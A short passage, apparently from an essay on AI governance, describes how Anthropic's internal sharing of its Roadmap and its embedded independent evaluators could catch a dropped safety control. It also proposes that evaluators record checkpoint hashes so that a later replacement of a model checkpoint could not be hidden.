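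Anthropic gives the unredacted version of its Roadmap to all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, so many people could notice if it quietly dropped a planned control. It has also committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than outside testers usually get. If those evaluators received the hash of each checkpoint as the company saved it, an executive who later replaced a checkpoint would also have to change another organisation's record to hide the replacement.
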